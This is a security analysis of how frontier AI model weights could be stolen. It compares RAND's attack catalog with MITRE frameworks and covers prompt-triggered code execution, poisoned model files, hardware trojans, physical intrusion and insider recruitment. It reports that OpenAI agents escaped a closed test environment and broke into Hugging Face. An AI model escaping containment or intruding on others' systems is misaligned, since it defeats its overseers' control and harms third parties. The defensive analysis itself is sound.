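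RAND lists the Ray framework under intentional compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, but it describes vulnerabilities in Ray without suggesting that anyone planted them. By RAND's definitions, the case seems to belong under existing vulnerabilities. The distinction affects defense because a company can respond to an accidental flaw by updating the software or restricting access to it, but if someone has planted malicious code, the update itself may deliver it.

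LeftoverLocals has a narrower effect because it helps only an attacker who already has a program running on the same machine. In the hypothetical cluster above, a leak from one accelerator could reveal at most a twentieth of the weights, so the thief would have to repeat the attack across the cluster and combine the pieces. The leak could also reveal the model's responses, which may well be the more immediate danger on a shared chip.

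ShellTorch targets a more exposed part of the cluster, TorchServe, which is software for serving PyTorch models. An attacker who can run code inside TorchServe is in a program that must be able to load the weights. RAND describes ShellTorch as an exploit and reports no attack that used it, so it is good evidence that such attacks work, but not of how often they happen.

A more recent, real intrusion took place at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents needed only a dataset to get in, though a company might reasonably have thought of datasets as material to process rather than as programs.

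RAND expects AI infrastructure to be less secure than ordinary software, partly because developers use firmware that nobody has audited. In 2024, researchers were still frequently reporting severe flaws in GPU drivers, and no public program paid outsiders to find them. RAND considers PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA (Nvidia's GPU programming platform) unlikely to be secure because they depend on so much other code or are too flexible. In its discussion of SL3, RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability." On this view, a developer should worry more about how much software can reach the weights than about whether TorchServe has another flaw.

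### Code that arrives with AI material

An attacker can also tamper with something in the supply chain before the developer brings it into the cluster. RAND includes GPU hardware, training data labels, machine-learning software and models in this supply chain. In one clear case, attackers planted a malicious component in the test version of PyTorch.

Notebooks carry a similar risk. RAND cites malicious instructions in notebooks shared on Google Colab, a service many researchers use to run code. Running one of these notebooks could give the attacker access to files in the user's Google Drive. At an AI developer, those files might include a researcher's credentials for the cluster.

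Model files can contain code as well as weights. MITRE defines the Execution tactic in ATLAS partly in terms of malicious code embedded in AI artifacts. Pickle, a common file format that MITRE names, can carry instructions that run when a program loads the file. A research team that downloads a public model to compare it with its own may therefore run a stranger's code near its own weights. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but the software that reads them can still have flaws.

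Ordinary software companies also download code from strangers, so existing theories of supply chain attacks cover these cases. The difference is that people don't always recognize notebooks and model files as code. A security team that reviews every new software package might let researchers exchange these files freely, assuming they are documents or data.

### When a prompt runs code

RAND's third vector that leads to running code starts with a prompt. Some applications run programs that a model writes, for instance to do a calculation. If an attacker's prompt causes the model to write a harmful program, the application may run it.

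MathGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code and ran it. An attacker manipulated the model into producing code that exposed the application's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords or access keys. The attacker could also make MathGPT run code that never finished. In another case, Nvidia's security testers found that a prompt could cause code to run through a flaw in LangChain, software for building applications around language models.

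These cases show that the method works, but not that it gets an attacker to the weights. MathGPT was an application built on OpenAI's model, so running code in the application did not put the attacker on the servers where OpenAI kept GPT-3. The risk of weight theft depends on where the model-generated code runs and what it can access from there. An attacker gains little from running code on an isolated machine with no credentials, but a prompt that runs code on the inference server gives the attacker a foothold on a machine that holds the weights.

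Isolation can also fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. Nobody outside had prompted them to escape, but the incident shows that developers should not treat such an environment as a complete barrier between a model's code and everything else.

RAND leaves out prompt injection that does not lead to running code, because it is less likely to help steal weights. But it notes that if a company uses a model to spot malicious prompts or network traffic, an attacker who manipulates that model may get past a defense and continue toward the weights by other means.

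ATT&CK used to cover little of this, but version 20 covers more. 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese security news article, lists prompt injection and taking information out through AI agents among the new material. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions, which matches the increase of five techniques and four sub-techniques in MITRE's totals between April and October. ATT&CK itself, like ATLAS, therefore now includes a technique related to RAND's vector, although prompt injection is a much broader idea than getting a model to run code.

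### What makes an attack AI-specific

RAND says its AI-specific attacks target AI infrastructure and "are only relevant for AI systems." But it also counts flaws in machine-learning software, and sabotage of that software, as special cases of general attacks, and says that prompt-triggered code execution overlaps with ordinary code execution. The category needs a clearer test. Possible tests include which component is under attack, what skill the attacker needs, and which defense would stop the attack. A flaw in a GPU driver, or code run through a prompt, would count as AI-specific under some of these tests and general under others.

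It is hard to tell whether an attack is specific to AI from the component it targets. If the component must exist only in AI systems, attacks on GPU drivers don't count, because gamers and film studios use those drivers too. If AI systems only have to depend on the component, attacks on GPU drivers count, but so do attacks on Linux. Running code through a prompt is a stronger candidate because the attack needs a model to turn text into a program, though the component that runs the program may be an ordinary Python installation.

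RAND suggests the second test when it says that exploiting machine-learning software may take less skill in finding vulnerabilities, because the software is less secure, but more knowledge of machine learning. The need for more machine-learning knowledge is doubtful for a GPU driver, since someone looking for a flaw there needs to understand memory and hardware but could succeed without knowing how a model learns. Manipulating a model through a prompt does require some sense of how models respond, though not necessarily any training in machine learning. Skill is also an unstable basis for a category. The Hugging Face intruders were AI agents, and a catalog should not have to reclassify an attack whenever a tool makes it easier.

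A driver flaw is not a new kind of attack, mainly because security teams already know how to defend against it. They install updates, limit who can run programs on the machine and avoid sharing chips between users who don't trust each other. These measures may be harder to apply in a cluster. An update might interrupt a training run that occupies thousands of chips, for example, which is a reason to plan updates around checkpoints.

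Harmful prompts need a different defense, because the application is supposed to accept text from strangers and a model cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate request from an instruction to misbehave. RAND recommends measures that apply only to models, such as training them on adversarial inputs, adding a secret prefix to each prompt and detecting suspicious prompts. Its experts were uncertain how well many AI-specific measures work, so a developer also needs the ordinary precaution of running the model's code where it can do little harm.

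By this test, prompt-triggered code execution belongs in the AI-specific category and a driver flaw does not. The test would also settle a case that RAND puts under existing vulnerabilities, in which a model's output triggers a flaw in another program. RAND compares this to a 2017 flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, which failed to clean up its error messages properly. The remedy for both is to have the receiving program treat the text as untrusted, regardless of its source.

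The test resembles the rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adopted for the Insights catalog, under which a vector should be listed separately only if it needs distinct security measures. Applied strictly, it would move RAND's first two AI-specific vectors into the general categories and leave only prompt-triggered code execution, extraction and distillation as AI-specific.

RAND had a practical reason to be less strict. A security team that has spent years protecting web servers and laptops may never have examined a GPU driver or a model registry, and with a heading about AI, the team is more likely to check them. A note under the general categories could serve the same purpose if it named the components. "Exploiting known flaws" would then list drivers, inference servers and schedulers alongside browsers and email software, and the team that installs updates would know that it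 had to update the cluster too.

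## Physical access, emanations and altered hardware

Even if a developer takes its training cluster off the internet and installs every update, someone dressed as a cleaner may still get to a keyboard. RAND lists seven vectors for unauthorized physical access and three for data or networks that are hard to reach, together just over a quarter of its catalog. Most are close-access attacks, which need someone or something physically near the target equipment. ATT&CK only partly matches these vectors, and the gaps mostly concern the building and the people in it.

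### Seven ways to reach the machines

| RAND vector | What the attacker does | A case RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Breaks in, poses as someone with a reason to be there, or uses a real cleaning or maintenance job | Keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui's London office |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaves a USB stick or similar device for an employee to plug in | Infection of the US Defense Department in 2008 |
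| Physical access to devices in other locations | Gets at a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport | Suspected copying of a US commerce secretary's laptop on a trip to China in 2007 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | Defeats the software behind locks, alarms and cameras | Intrusion into Verkada security cameras |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Opens or disturbs a chip built to resist tampering | Laboratory methods, such as freezing memory chips |
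| Armed break-in | Sends trained people who may drug or attack guards | Robbery of a Chicago data facility |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site with troops | Myanmar's 2021 coup |

Attackers posing as overnight janitors tried to steal hundreds of millions of pounds from the bank Sumitomo Mitsui by installing keyloggers, which record what people type, on its computers. The case illustrates RAND's argument that encryption alone cannot protect a machine that an attacker can touch. The intruder may be unable to read an encrypted disk during the visit, but a keylogger records the password the next time an employee types it, and planted software can copy the data once the employee unlocks it.

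The tools are cheap. In 2024 RAND priced a USB drive that types an attacker's commands at $80, and a cable with a hidden chip for remote control at $180. The attacker doesn't need to enter the building if an employee carries the device in. The agent.btz malware that infected the Defense Department in 2008 came from a USB device that someone found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East. The episode led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

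Attackers may avoid physical attacks because they are more likely to be caught and face heavier penalties, as many people assume, but RAND thinks this depends on how hard the job is. For an easy one, a capable group can anonymously hire local criminals and run almost no risk itself. RAND also cites a database of more than 20,000 publicly reported American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element. It warns that the database may define "physical" differently, so the figure is weak evidence of how often anyone breaks into an office, and weaker evidence for data centers.

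Devices outside the office are easier to reach. RAND describes a NASA employee whom US border officials detained after a trip to Chile and pressured into letting them search his work phone. Few people travel with frontier model weights on their laptops, so for a weight thief this vector mostly yields passwords and keys. The Insights catalog treats it as more serious, because a researcher's laptop may well contain the code and notes that an insight thief wants.

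RAND writes that the intruders in the Verkada case gained access to hundreds of thousands of cameras, but the headline of the news report it cites gives 150,000. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Verkada reported that the intruders had viewed video and images from a subset of its customers. RAND includes the case because a burglar could use such access to find the cameras' blind spots or turn the cameras off, though nobody is known to have used it for a burglary.

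The evidence for breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, such as the security modules companies use to store encryption keys, comes mostly from laboratories. RAND expects that only large organizations that regularly carry out physical attacks would develop the skills, though it considers the attacks well within reach of skilled state teams. It also noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks, so a developer that adopted it to shield weights from its own administrators would still have needed to control physical access to the machines.

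The insight report keeps all seven physical vectors and adds two, shoulder surfing and the removal of devices and storage. Removal would also belong on a list for weights. RAND mentions discarded storage under direct physical access, but a technician who replaces a failed drive in a storage cluster may be holding part of a checkpoint. The defense in that case is to account for every drive rather than to keep strangers out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a US Navy contractor who took and resold computer equipment, including hard drives.

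### Isolated networks, leaked signals and tapped lines

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, but people still need to move files in and out, usually on USB drives, and malware can travel with them. The malware infects a connected computer, copies itself to a drive plugged in there, and runs when that drive is used on the isolated network. RAND reports that the security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that crossed air gaps this way over 15 years. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when someone inserted the drive, and almost half let the attackers send commands in and get answers back.

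ESET suspected that states were behind all 17 programs. This is good evidence that state teams can cross an air gap, but it is not evidence that ordinary criminals do. Seventeen in 15 years is not many, but several ran for years before anyone noticed them, so the true number is probably higher.

An air gap can also fail without malware. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks that test their own isolation had about 300 unintended communication events a year. That figure is one person's recollection, but even a much lower number would give a patient attacker some openings. An attacker could also create an opening by disrupting an important service, hoping that staff will connect an outside device to fix it. RAND's SL5 rules forbid connecting such a device even during an outage, which would be hard for a company to follow while customers are waiting.

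#### Side channels and emanations

A side channel is a way of learning what a computer is processing from a by-product of its work, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. An emanation is a signal that equipment gives off unintentionally, such as radio waves, sound or light. Attacks that read emanations are often called TEMPEST attacks.

Governments knew about emanations long before the public did. RAND dates American awareness to the Second World War, and the first unclassified paper to 1985. In one early case, the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The equipment needed has since become ordinary. A 2023 paper showed that, in some circumstances, software could identify a password with high probability from a mobile phone recording of the typing. An attacker who infected an employee's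 phone could make such a recording without going near the office.

Some side channels leak information between programs or chips in the same machine, without an emanation detectable from the next room. Two programs on one cloud server may share a cache, a small store of recently used data, and one program can learn about the other from what the cache holds. Researchers have shown similar leaks between programs that share a GPU and between GPUs in one machine. RAND puts these leaks in the same vector as the embassy microphones, although the defenses differ. Shielding a room blocks radio signals but doesn't stop a hostile program on the same chip. Using a private server keeps other customers' programs off the hardware, which still emits radio waves. The later insight report's test is whether an attack needs distinct security measures, and by that test, leaks through shared hardware and leaks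 through emanations should probably be two vectors.

Either kind of leak matters for weights mainly because it can reveal a key. The ultrasound method that RAND lists under air-gapped networks differs from both because the attacker has already infected the machine and makes it transmit on purpose. Security researchers call this a covert channel.

#### Wiretaps and hidden microphones

RAND's third vector for hard-to-reach data covers listening to conversations, planting microphones or cameras, and tapping cables. By 1947 the Soviet Union had a forerunner of the laser microphone that reflected an infrared beam off windows to overhear conversations from up to 1,600 feet away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add the example of the carved Great Seal of the United States that the Soviets gave to the American embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device that worked when someone outside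 aimed radio waves at it, and US intelligence did not find the device until 1952.

A microphone will not capture a model's weights, because a trillion numbers are too many to read aloud. A cable tap might capture them if a developer sent them between data centers unencrypted, but even RAND's lowest security level calls for encryption there. Eavesdropping is therefore useful mainly for preparing a theft, by picking up passwords or gossip that might help with blackmail.

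The same equipment can complete a theft of insights, because a diagram or a short technical conversation may be enough. The insight report therefore lists nine vectors for hard-to-reach data, compared with three in RAND's first report. It cites experiments at 46 companies in which testers read sensitive information off screens and desks in 91 percent of attempts, and within 15 minutes in about half of them. These findings matter for protecting a training method but have little bearing on a weight file.

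### Physical attacks in the general lists

Several ATT&CK techniques involve a physical object. Hardware Additions covers connecting an unauthorized accessory, computer or network device to the target's systems. Replication Through Removable Media covers malware that spreads on removable drives, and Exfiltration Over Physical Medium covers carrying data out on one. Supply Chain Compromise also has a sub-technique for hardware.

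ATT&CK's Exfiltration Over Physical Medium technique is important for weights because a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying it out.

The descriptions of these techniques all start where a device connects to a computer. An analyst could record the Sumitomo Mitsui case as Hardware Additions, if the keyloggers were physical devices, and as Input Capture for the recorded keystrokes. Neither label would cover the janitor disguise, the guard who let the intruders in, or their ability to work unobserved at night. A security team reading those entries would think to lock down its USB ports, but probably not to check how the building vets its cleaners. ATT&CK also has no evident technique for picking up emanations from outside.

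ATLAS does not fill these gaps, because its Physical Environment Access entry covers access to the places where a model's data is collected. That includes sticking tape on a road sign to fool a car's camera, but not walking into the data center where the car company trained its model, unless the model's data also comes from there.

CAPEC, MITRE's catalog of common attack patterns, is a general security taxonomy that covers physical attacks, although these two databases might suggest that RAND had to supply that coverage. Three of its six domains are hardware, supply chain and physical security. (The others are software, communications and social engineering.) Its physical patterns include picking locks and cloning access cards. In the table, "none" means no evident match.

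| Attack | RAND vector | ATT&CK | CAPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infecting a computer with a USB stick | Malicious placement of portable devices | Replication Through Removable Media | USB Memory Attacks |
| Getting past a lock or card reader | Direct physical access; evasion of physical access control systems | None | Bypassing Physical Security |
| Stealing a laptop | Physical access to devices in other locations | None | Physical Theft |
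| Picking up signals that equipment gives off | Side-channel attacks | None | Compromising Emanations Attack |
| Swapping a component before delivery | Services and equipment the organization uses | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | Malicious Hardware Component Replacement |
| Overpowering the guards | Armed break-in | None | None |
| Seizing the site with troops | Military takeover | None | None |

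RAND does not name CAPEC among the frameworks it drew on. It could have taken some ready-made descriptions from CAPEC, particularly for locks and altered components, but CAPEC would not have shown which attackers can carry out these attacks or how the attacks relate to weights. Among the physical attacks in the table, though, RAND's only real additions to the general lists are the ones that use force.

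### Interdiction and altered components

An attacker who cannot reach a machine in its data center may be able to intercept it on its way to the buyer and alter it, which is called interdiction. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that attackers can do this to one customer's shipment or to a whole product line, and that the manufacturer and the delivery company may not know.

Two examples became public in 2015. In the first, the hacking group known as Equation Group added malware to CD-ROMs of the proceedings mailed to people who had attended a scientific conference in Houston. In the second, the US National Security Agency allegedly intercepted network devices bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, installed malware and sent them on, which reportedly gave the agency access to part of Syria's mobile phone network. According to a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier,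 which the insight report cites, Cisco responded to such reports by shipping equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder. This suggests that manufacturers took the reports seriously.

Both cases involve added software. Secretly added or altered chips are a more frightening possibility, but the public evidence for them is much weaker. RAND lists an allegation that Chinese tampering with hardware gave access to the servers of leading American companies and government suppliers. In the best-known version, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on server boards made by Supermicro, and that some of the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and no one has publicly produced an altered board. RAND also lists alleged Chinese efforts to use equipment from Huawei and ZTE against the United States. Huawei has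 repeatedly denied that it would allow this.

The interdiction cases make it reasonable for a catalog to include altered hardware, since someone who can open a box and install malware can also swap a part. Citing the Supermicro story as evidence that this has happened to a data center would be a mistake. RAND writes "allegedly", but it lists the story alongside well-documented intrusions such as SolarWinds, and a hurried reader could easily give them equal weight.

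The experts consulted for the insight report considered hardware compromise much harder than software compromise for amateurs and lone professionals, because it needs physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running operation. A small developer can therefore work on securing its software dependencies first, but a developer that expects state attackers has to consider hardware as well.

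#### A chip that leaks weights by radio

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) designed one that leaks a model from a small wireless device. They assume that the chip's designer or manufacturer is the attacker or works for one, and that the attacker already knows the model's architecture.

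Every Wi-Fi transmission is split into frames, and each frame opens with a standard pattern that helps the receiver synchronize. The trojan reads one byte of the weights from memory and makes slight changes to the pattern to encode it. An ordinary receiver uses the pattern to synchronize and then discards it, so the owner's connection works as usual. The attacker's receiver, which has to be within Wi-Fi range, measures the changes and collects the model byte by byte. When the device sends full-sized frames, one cycle takes about 322 microseconds, so the rate is:

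1 byte ÷ 0.000322 seconds ≈ 3,105 bytes per second

| What leaks | Size | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed model that reads handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| Model that finds objects in pictures | 10 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Model that classifies pictures | 22 megabytes | About 2 hours |
| A terabyte of weights at the same rate | 1 terabyte | About 10 years |

The first three times come from the paper, and the last applies the same rate to a frontier-sized file. With a strong signal, one copy was accurate enough for the stolen model to perform as well as the original. With a signal near the minimum for reliable fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, which ruined most of the models. The attacker could repair them by collecting nine copies and taking the most common value of each bit, which would increase the two hours to about 18.

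The trojan would be hard to find. It added only about 1 percent to the circuit's logic, and the usual detection methods need either the original design files or a chip known to be clean, neither of which the customer has. One published detector, a neural network trained on recorded signals, recognizes this type of leak, but Barbaza and colleagues expect that an attacker could evade it with a new type of leak.

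The circuit board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the team fed the weights to the transmitter from outside. The experiment shows that the radio channel works, but it did not test whether a trojan can take weights from an accelerator in use. Barbaza and colleagues argue that the missing accelerator should make no difference, because the trojan only has to read memory. That is plausible for a chip that holds the whole model.

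Very little of the radio part carries over to a data center. Servers there communicate by cable, and RAND's SL4 measures include removing Wi-Fi modules and antennas from the machines that hold weights. The receiver would also have to be within about 30 to 50 meters indoors. If a 2-terabyte model were spread over 20 accelerators, and each somehow had a radio and could leak its 100 gigabytes at the full rate, the theft would still take about a year, and so many transmitters would interfere with one another. A trojan this simple couldn't shorten that time by compressing the weights, because it sends the bytes as it finds them. It could leak a 32-byte encryption key in about a hundredth of a second.

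The broader lesson does carry over to data centers. A manufacturer can connect a chip's memory to a transmitter with almost no extra circuitry, and the buyer will have trouble noticing. The obvious transmitter in a data center is the network adapter, which is much faster than the hidden Wi-Fi channel, though Barbaza and colleagues did not test one. Traffic from a tampered adapter would still have to pass through the developer's own network, where a limit on outgoing data could slow it.

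### Whether force belongs on a company's list

Some would say that RAND's last two physical vectors don't belong in guidance for a company. Police deal with armed robbers, armies deal with other armies, and a security manager can do nothing about a "military takeover." RAND's framing gives this view some support. The report concentrates on what AI organizations can do themselves and puts government action outside its scope. It also says that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to take the weights secretly rather than by open military force.

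The objection fails for armed break-ins. The robbery of a commercial data facility in Chicago was the fourth break-in there in two years, so it was foreseeable. Building owners can also protect against robbers. At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines, and at SL5 for several armed guards at all times. A state might also hesitate to send an armed team, because such highly trained people are easier to trace back to it.

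Military takeover is harder to justify as a catalog entry. No company will hire enough guards to hold off an army, and the victim knows about a seizure immediately, so its government can respond in ways it can't after a secret theft. RAND says a takeover is not too difficult for a state's forces, but it considers significant retaliation likely.

The company does, however, decide what the soldiers would find. RAND's SL5 design keeps weights either on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-resistant devices that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI in 2024. Troops who captured one intact might still be able to run the model on it, so the developer would also need a way to lock them out. SL5 also forbids spare encryption keys, so destroying the keys makes the stored weights permanently unreadable. With some warning, staff could destroy the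 keys before an invader reached them, though the company would lose its own copy of the weights too unless another site had one. Engineers have to make these choices when they design the system, and might never consider them if the catalog stopped at burglary.

The soldiers might also come from the developer's own country, as they did in Myanmar. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. Advice to leave such threats to national defense doesn't help a company there. The company can only choose where to build and who outside the country holds the keys.

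Military takeover belongs in the catalog, with a note that the entry is meant for governments and whoever chooses the site. It should not count toward a company's score in the same way as an unlocked server room, which the company could fix quickly.

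## Recruitment, coercion and insiders

An attacker with an employee's help may not need to pose as a janitor or break into anything. People often confuse three terms for the ways employees end up helping. Social engineering is tricking someone into helping the attacker. Human intelligence, as RAND uses the term, is recruiting, coercing or placing someone. An insider threat is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. One theft can fit more than one term, because the first two are methods and the third is a kind of person.

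| What happens | Social engineering | Human intelligence | Insider threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer gives a password to a caller posing as the IT department | Yes | No | No |
| An engineer takes money from a stranger to copy a file | No | Yes | Yes |
| A spy gets a job at the company and copies files | No | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer copies files to start a rival company | No | No | Yes |

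RAND lists social engineering among the attacks on credentials and gives human intelligence its own category, but it has no "insider" vector. It includes insiders in its OC3 attacker class, so the engineer in the last row fits an attacker class but no obvious attack vector. RAND also notes that much insider risk comes from people who mean no harm, and it covers their mistakes under other vectors, such as exposed credentials and wrong settings.

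### RAND's five ways of using people

| Vector | What the attacker does | A case RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades an employee, or finds one with a grievance or a cause | Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |
| Extortion | Threatens an employee or the employee's family | Russia's alleged threats to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers |
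| Candidate placement | Trains someone who then applies for a sensitive job | Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence |
| Organizational leverage attacks | Gains financial or legal power over the company and uses it to get access | The US accusation that Huawei used ordinary business deals to steal trade secrets |
| Organizationally approved access | Gets the company's leaders to allow access, often in secret | Carnivore, an internet wiretap tool of the FBI |

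RAND argues that recruitment is easier and safer for the attacker than most people assume, because recruiters can pretend to be anyone and to want anything. Most people imagine a foreign agent asking a loyal employee to betray the company, which many employees would refuse to do and some would report. But an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down, while one who wants the company to be more open might hear about a plan to expose its secrets. An employee who reports such an approach will name the wrong culprit.

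A bribe may also not look like one, as in RAND's example of paying someone to try out a new product. An employee who installs the product in good faith has been tricked, which is social engineering by the definitions above. RAND acknowledges that these boundaries are fuzzy.

Bribery can also lead to extortion. A recruiter might have a local criminal offer an employee $1,000 for a small favor, such as copying a seemingly harmless file, then threaten to report the employee unless the favors continue. States can threaten people with prison, but RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives.

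Candidate placement costs more and takes longer, but it can give an attacker reliable access for years. Because many companies look for similar qualifications, a state can train people before choosing a target. Two of RAND's examples have problems. RAND describes Philby as an executive of MI5, though he worked for MI6. It also lists Hanjuan Jin, an engineer who had been with Motorola for about nine years when US customs officers stopped her in 2007 with a one-way ticket to Beijing. A judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her of economic espionage, but neither verdict shows that anyone placed her at Motorola.

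The last two vectors target the company rather than one employee. For example, an investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the company's systems. No employee would have broken a rule, so a search for disloyal staff would find nothing. Carnivore is an odd example of approved access, because RAND describes leaders who accept payment, whereas the FBI used Carnivore with court authorization. A security team can do little once executives have agreed, so this entry is more useful to the board or a regulator.

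### Seduction, former employees and elicitation

The Insights catalog has seven vectors for human intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep four of the original five, drop organizationally approved access, and add seduction, risks from former employees, and elicitation.

RAND notes that recruiters meet their targets at conferences, in bars and online, and that some offer romance. One practical reason to list seduction separately is that it has its own protective measure. At the fourth of the five security levels for insights, staff must report certain relationships to the company.

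Former employees are a new entry because they still remember what they learned at the company. They matter for weight theft mostly when the company forgets to close their accounts or when they can tell an attacker which servers hold the model.

Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. A stranger at a conference might confidently say something wrong about a training method and wait for a researcher to correct it. Because the researcher has been tricked, elicitation could count as social engineering. But it involves no password or computer, so it doesn't fit well in RAND's category of attacks on credentials.

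According to a footnote in the same report, insider threats are "a distinct attack vector category", but none of the nine categories has that name. The closest is human intelligence. No category clearly covers an employee who steals insights without outside encouragement, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such a person as acting without authorization.

### What ATT&CK records about people

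ATT&CK has covered deception fairly well since version 19 introduced the Social Engineering technique. Positive Technologies explains that this technique extends to messaging apps. Its Impersonation sub-technique covers attackers who pose as someone the victim trusts.

ATT&CK has a technique for tricking a help-desk worker into resetting an administrator's password by impersonating the administrator, but none for paying the worker to reset it. The log shows the same reset in both cases, and the attacker then logs in, which ATT&CK classifies as Valid Accounts.

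MITRE does mention recruited employees in places. Its entry on LAPSUS$, which openly advertised for insiders, records that the group recruited employees to hand over credentials or install remote-control software. MITRE filed this under User Execution, a technique mainly about tricking users into opening a file or link, so someone looking for bribery in ATT&CK would probably not look there.

Valid Accounts is the usual label for insiders too. Exabeam, a security vendor, applies it to insiders who log in to machines they aren't approved to use. The label fits less well if an engineer opens only the files the job requires and then takes them home.

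### Whether an insider needs a separate entry

ATT&CK arguably covers insiders already. Anyone who steals weights over a network has to collect the files and move them out, and these actions look much the same whether the thief stole the password or was issued it. A limit on outgoing traffic slows insiders and outsiders alike. If attacks stopped by the same defense belong in one entry, insiders should share the existing entries for Collection and Exfiltration.

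Data on real insiders gives this some support. The security company RADICL's *Snitches Get Stitches* reports that the most common collection technique in a MITRE-affiliated database of insider cases is Data from Information Repositories, an ordinary ATT&CK technique. The repositories are mostly SharePoint or OneDrive.

The argument works for the copying but not for the recruitment or coercion that comes before it. A recruiter may approach an employee in a bar or threaten the employee's parent in another country, and neither will appear in the company's logs. By the time the logs record something, the theft may be nearly over. Recruitment and coercion also require different defenses. Traffic limits don't give an employee whose family is in danger someone at the company to turn to, or help a recruiter's next target recognize the approach.

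MITRE could add a technique for recruiting an employee to ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic. Supporters of ATT&CK could object that a database for network defenders should leave out what they cannot observe, but the tactic already includes buying exploits, which defenders cannot observe either. MITRE has good reasons for limiting ATT&CK to computer networks, but nothing in its method requires leaving recruitment out.

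Detection is also harder with insiders, because their normal work resembles the theft. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose 2,000 employees can read a set of confidential files and one of them is a thief. Monitoring software flags 95 percent of thieves, but also 1 percent of honest employees, or about 20 people. The chance that a flagged employee is the thief is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.99) ≈ 0.045

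An employee flagged by the software has less than a one in 20 chance of being a thief. Now suppose the security team learns from a source outside the network that the employee secretly runs a company in the same field, which is true of half of all thieves but only one honest employee in 200. If this is independent of the software's errors, it multiplies the odds by 100 and raises the chance to about 83 percent.

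A catalog could therefore use the ordinary techniques for an insider's later actions and still give recruitment, coercion and placement their own entries.

### A knowledge base of insiders who were caught

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to fill part of this gap with its Insider Threat Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTP) Knowledge Base. Companies in fields such as healthcare, finance and technology reviewed their own insider cases and labeled what each person did with existing ATT&CK techniques, proposing new ones where none fit. Sundar (2024), who leads the center's research program, counts 47 techniques, 29 sub-techniques and 36 mitigations in the knowledge base.

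The center's evidence rule is stricter than ATT&CK's. It includes only actions that insiders took in documented cases, and does not accept a red team's invention or an expert's forecast as sufficient evidence. The center criticizes defenders for concentrating on famous cases such as Edward Snowden and Robert Hanssen, and so preparing for "what is possible rather than what is probable."

RAND, by contrast, uses Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, as an example of bribery. A hospital that loses patient records to its own staff every year should probably follow the center's advice, but an AI developer has more reason to plan for an insider like Hanssen, because the loss from a single theft could be permanent.

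The first version covered only what insiders did on computer systems. It deliberately left out workplace violence and smuggling documents out on one's person. For version 2, the center widened the scope to include nontechnical signs it had found in the case data. Sundar calls these "observable human indicators" and describes them as objective, measurable attributes that complement the computer evidence.

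The center still leaves out motive and anything the insider did after leaving the computer. An employee blackmailed by a foreign state and one who wants to impress a new boss would get the same labels if they copied files in the same way. The labels help an analyst spot the copying, but a company can't learn from them how the blackmailer found the employee.

The data also have limits. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, reports that Jon Baker, research director of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, said the company had contributed a significant amount of the data needed to start the project. The center's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* (2024) describes the cases as detected and documented, and asks other organizations to contribute more. The data therefore leave out trained agents whom nobody caught, just as public reports leave out successful state hacking.

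Some of the advice also comes from work on outsiders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats* says that ATT&CK's mitigations and data sources were tested against external attackers. The center assumes that many or most of them also work against insiders, and is checking whether they do.

MITRE has a separate project, the Insider Threat Framework Initiative, which uses case data from government and industry to study psychological, social and physical signs of insider risk as well as digital ones. It criticizes existing frameworks for ignoring psychological and social factors, looking only at computers, or relying on poor data. This project comes closer to RAND's subject, but it focuses on signs of risk in employees, while RAND describes recruiters' methods.

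### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centers, and the job gave him permission to read confidential files about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a personal account on May 21, 2022. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files and founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build software for AI computing clusters.

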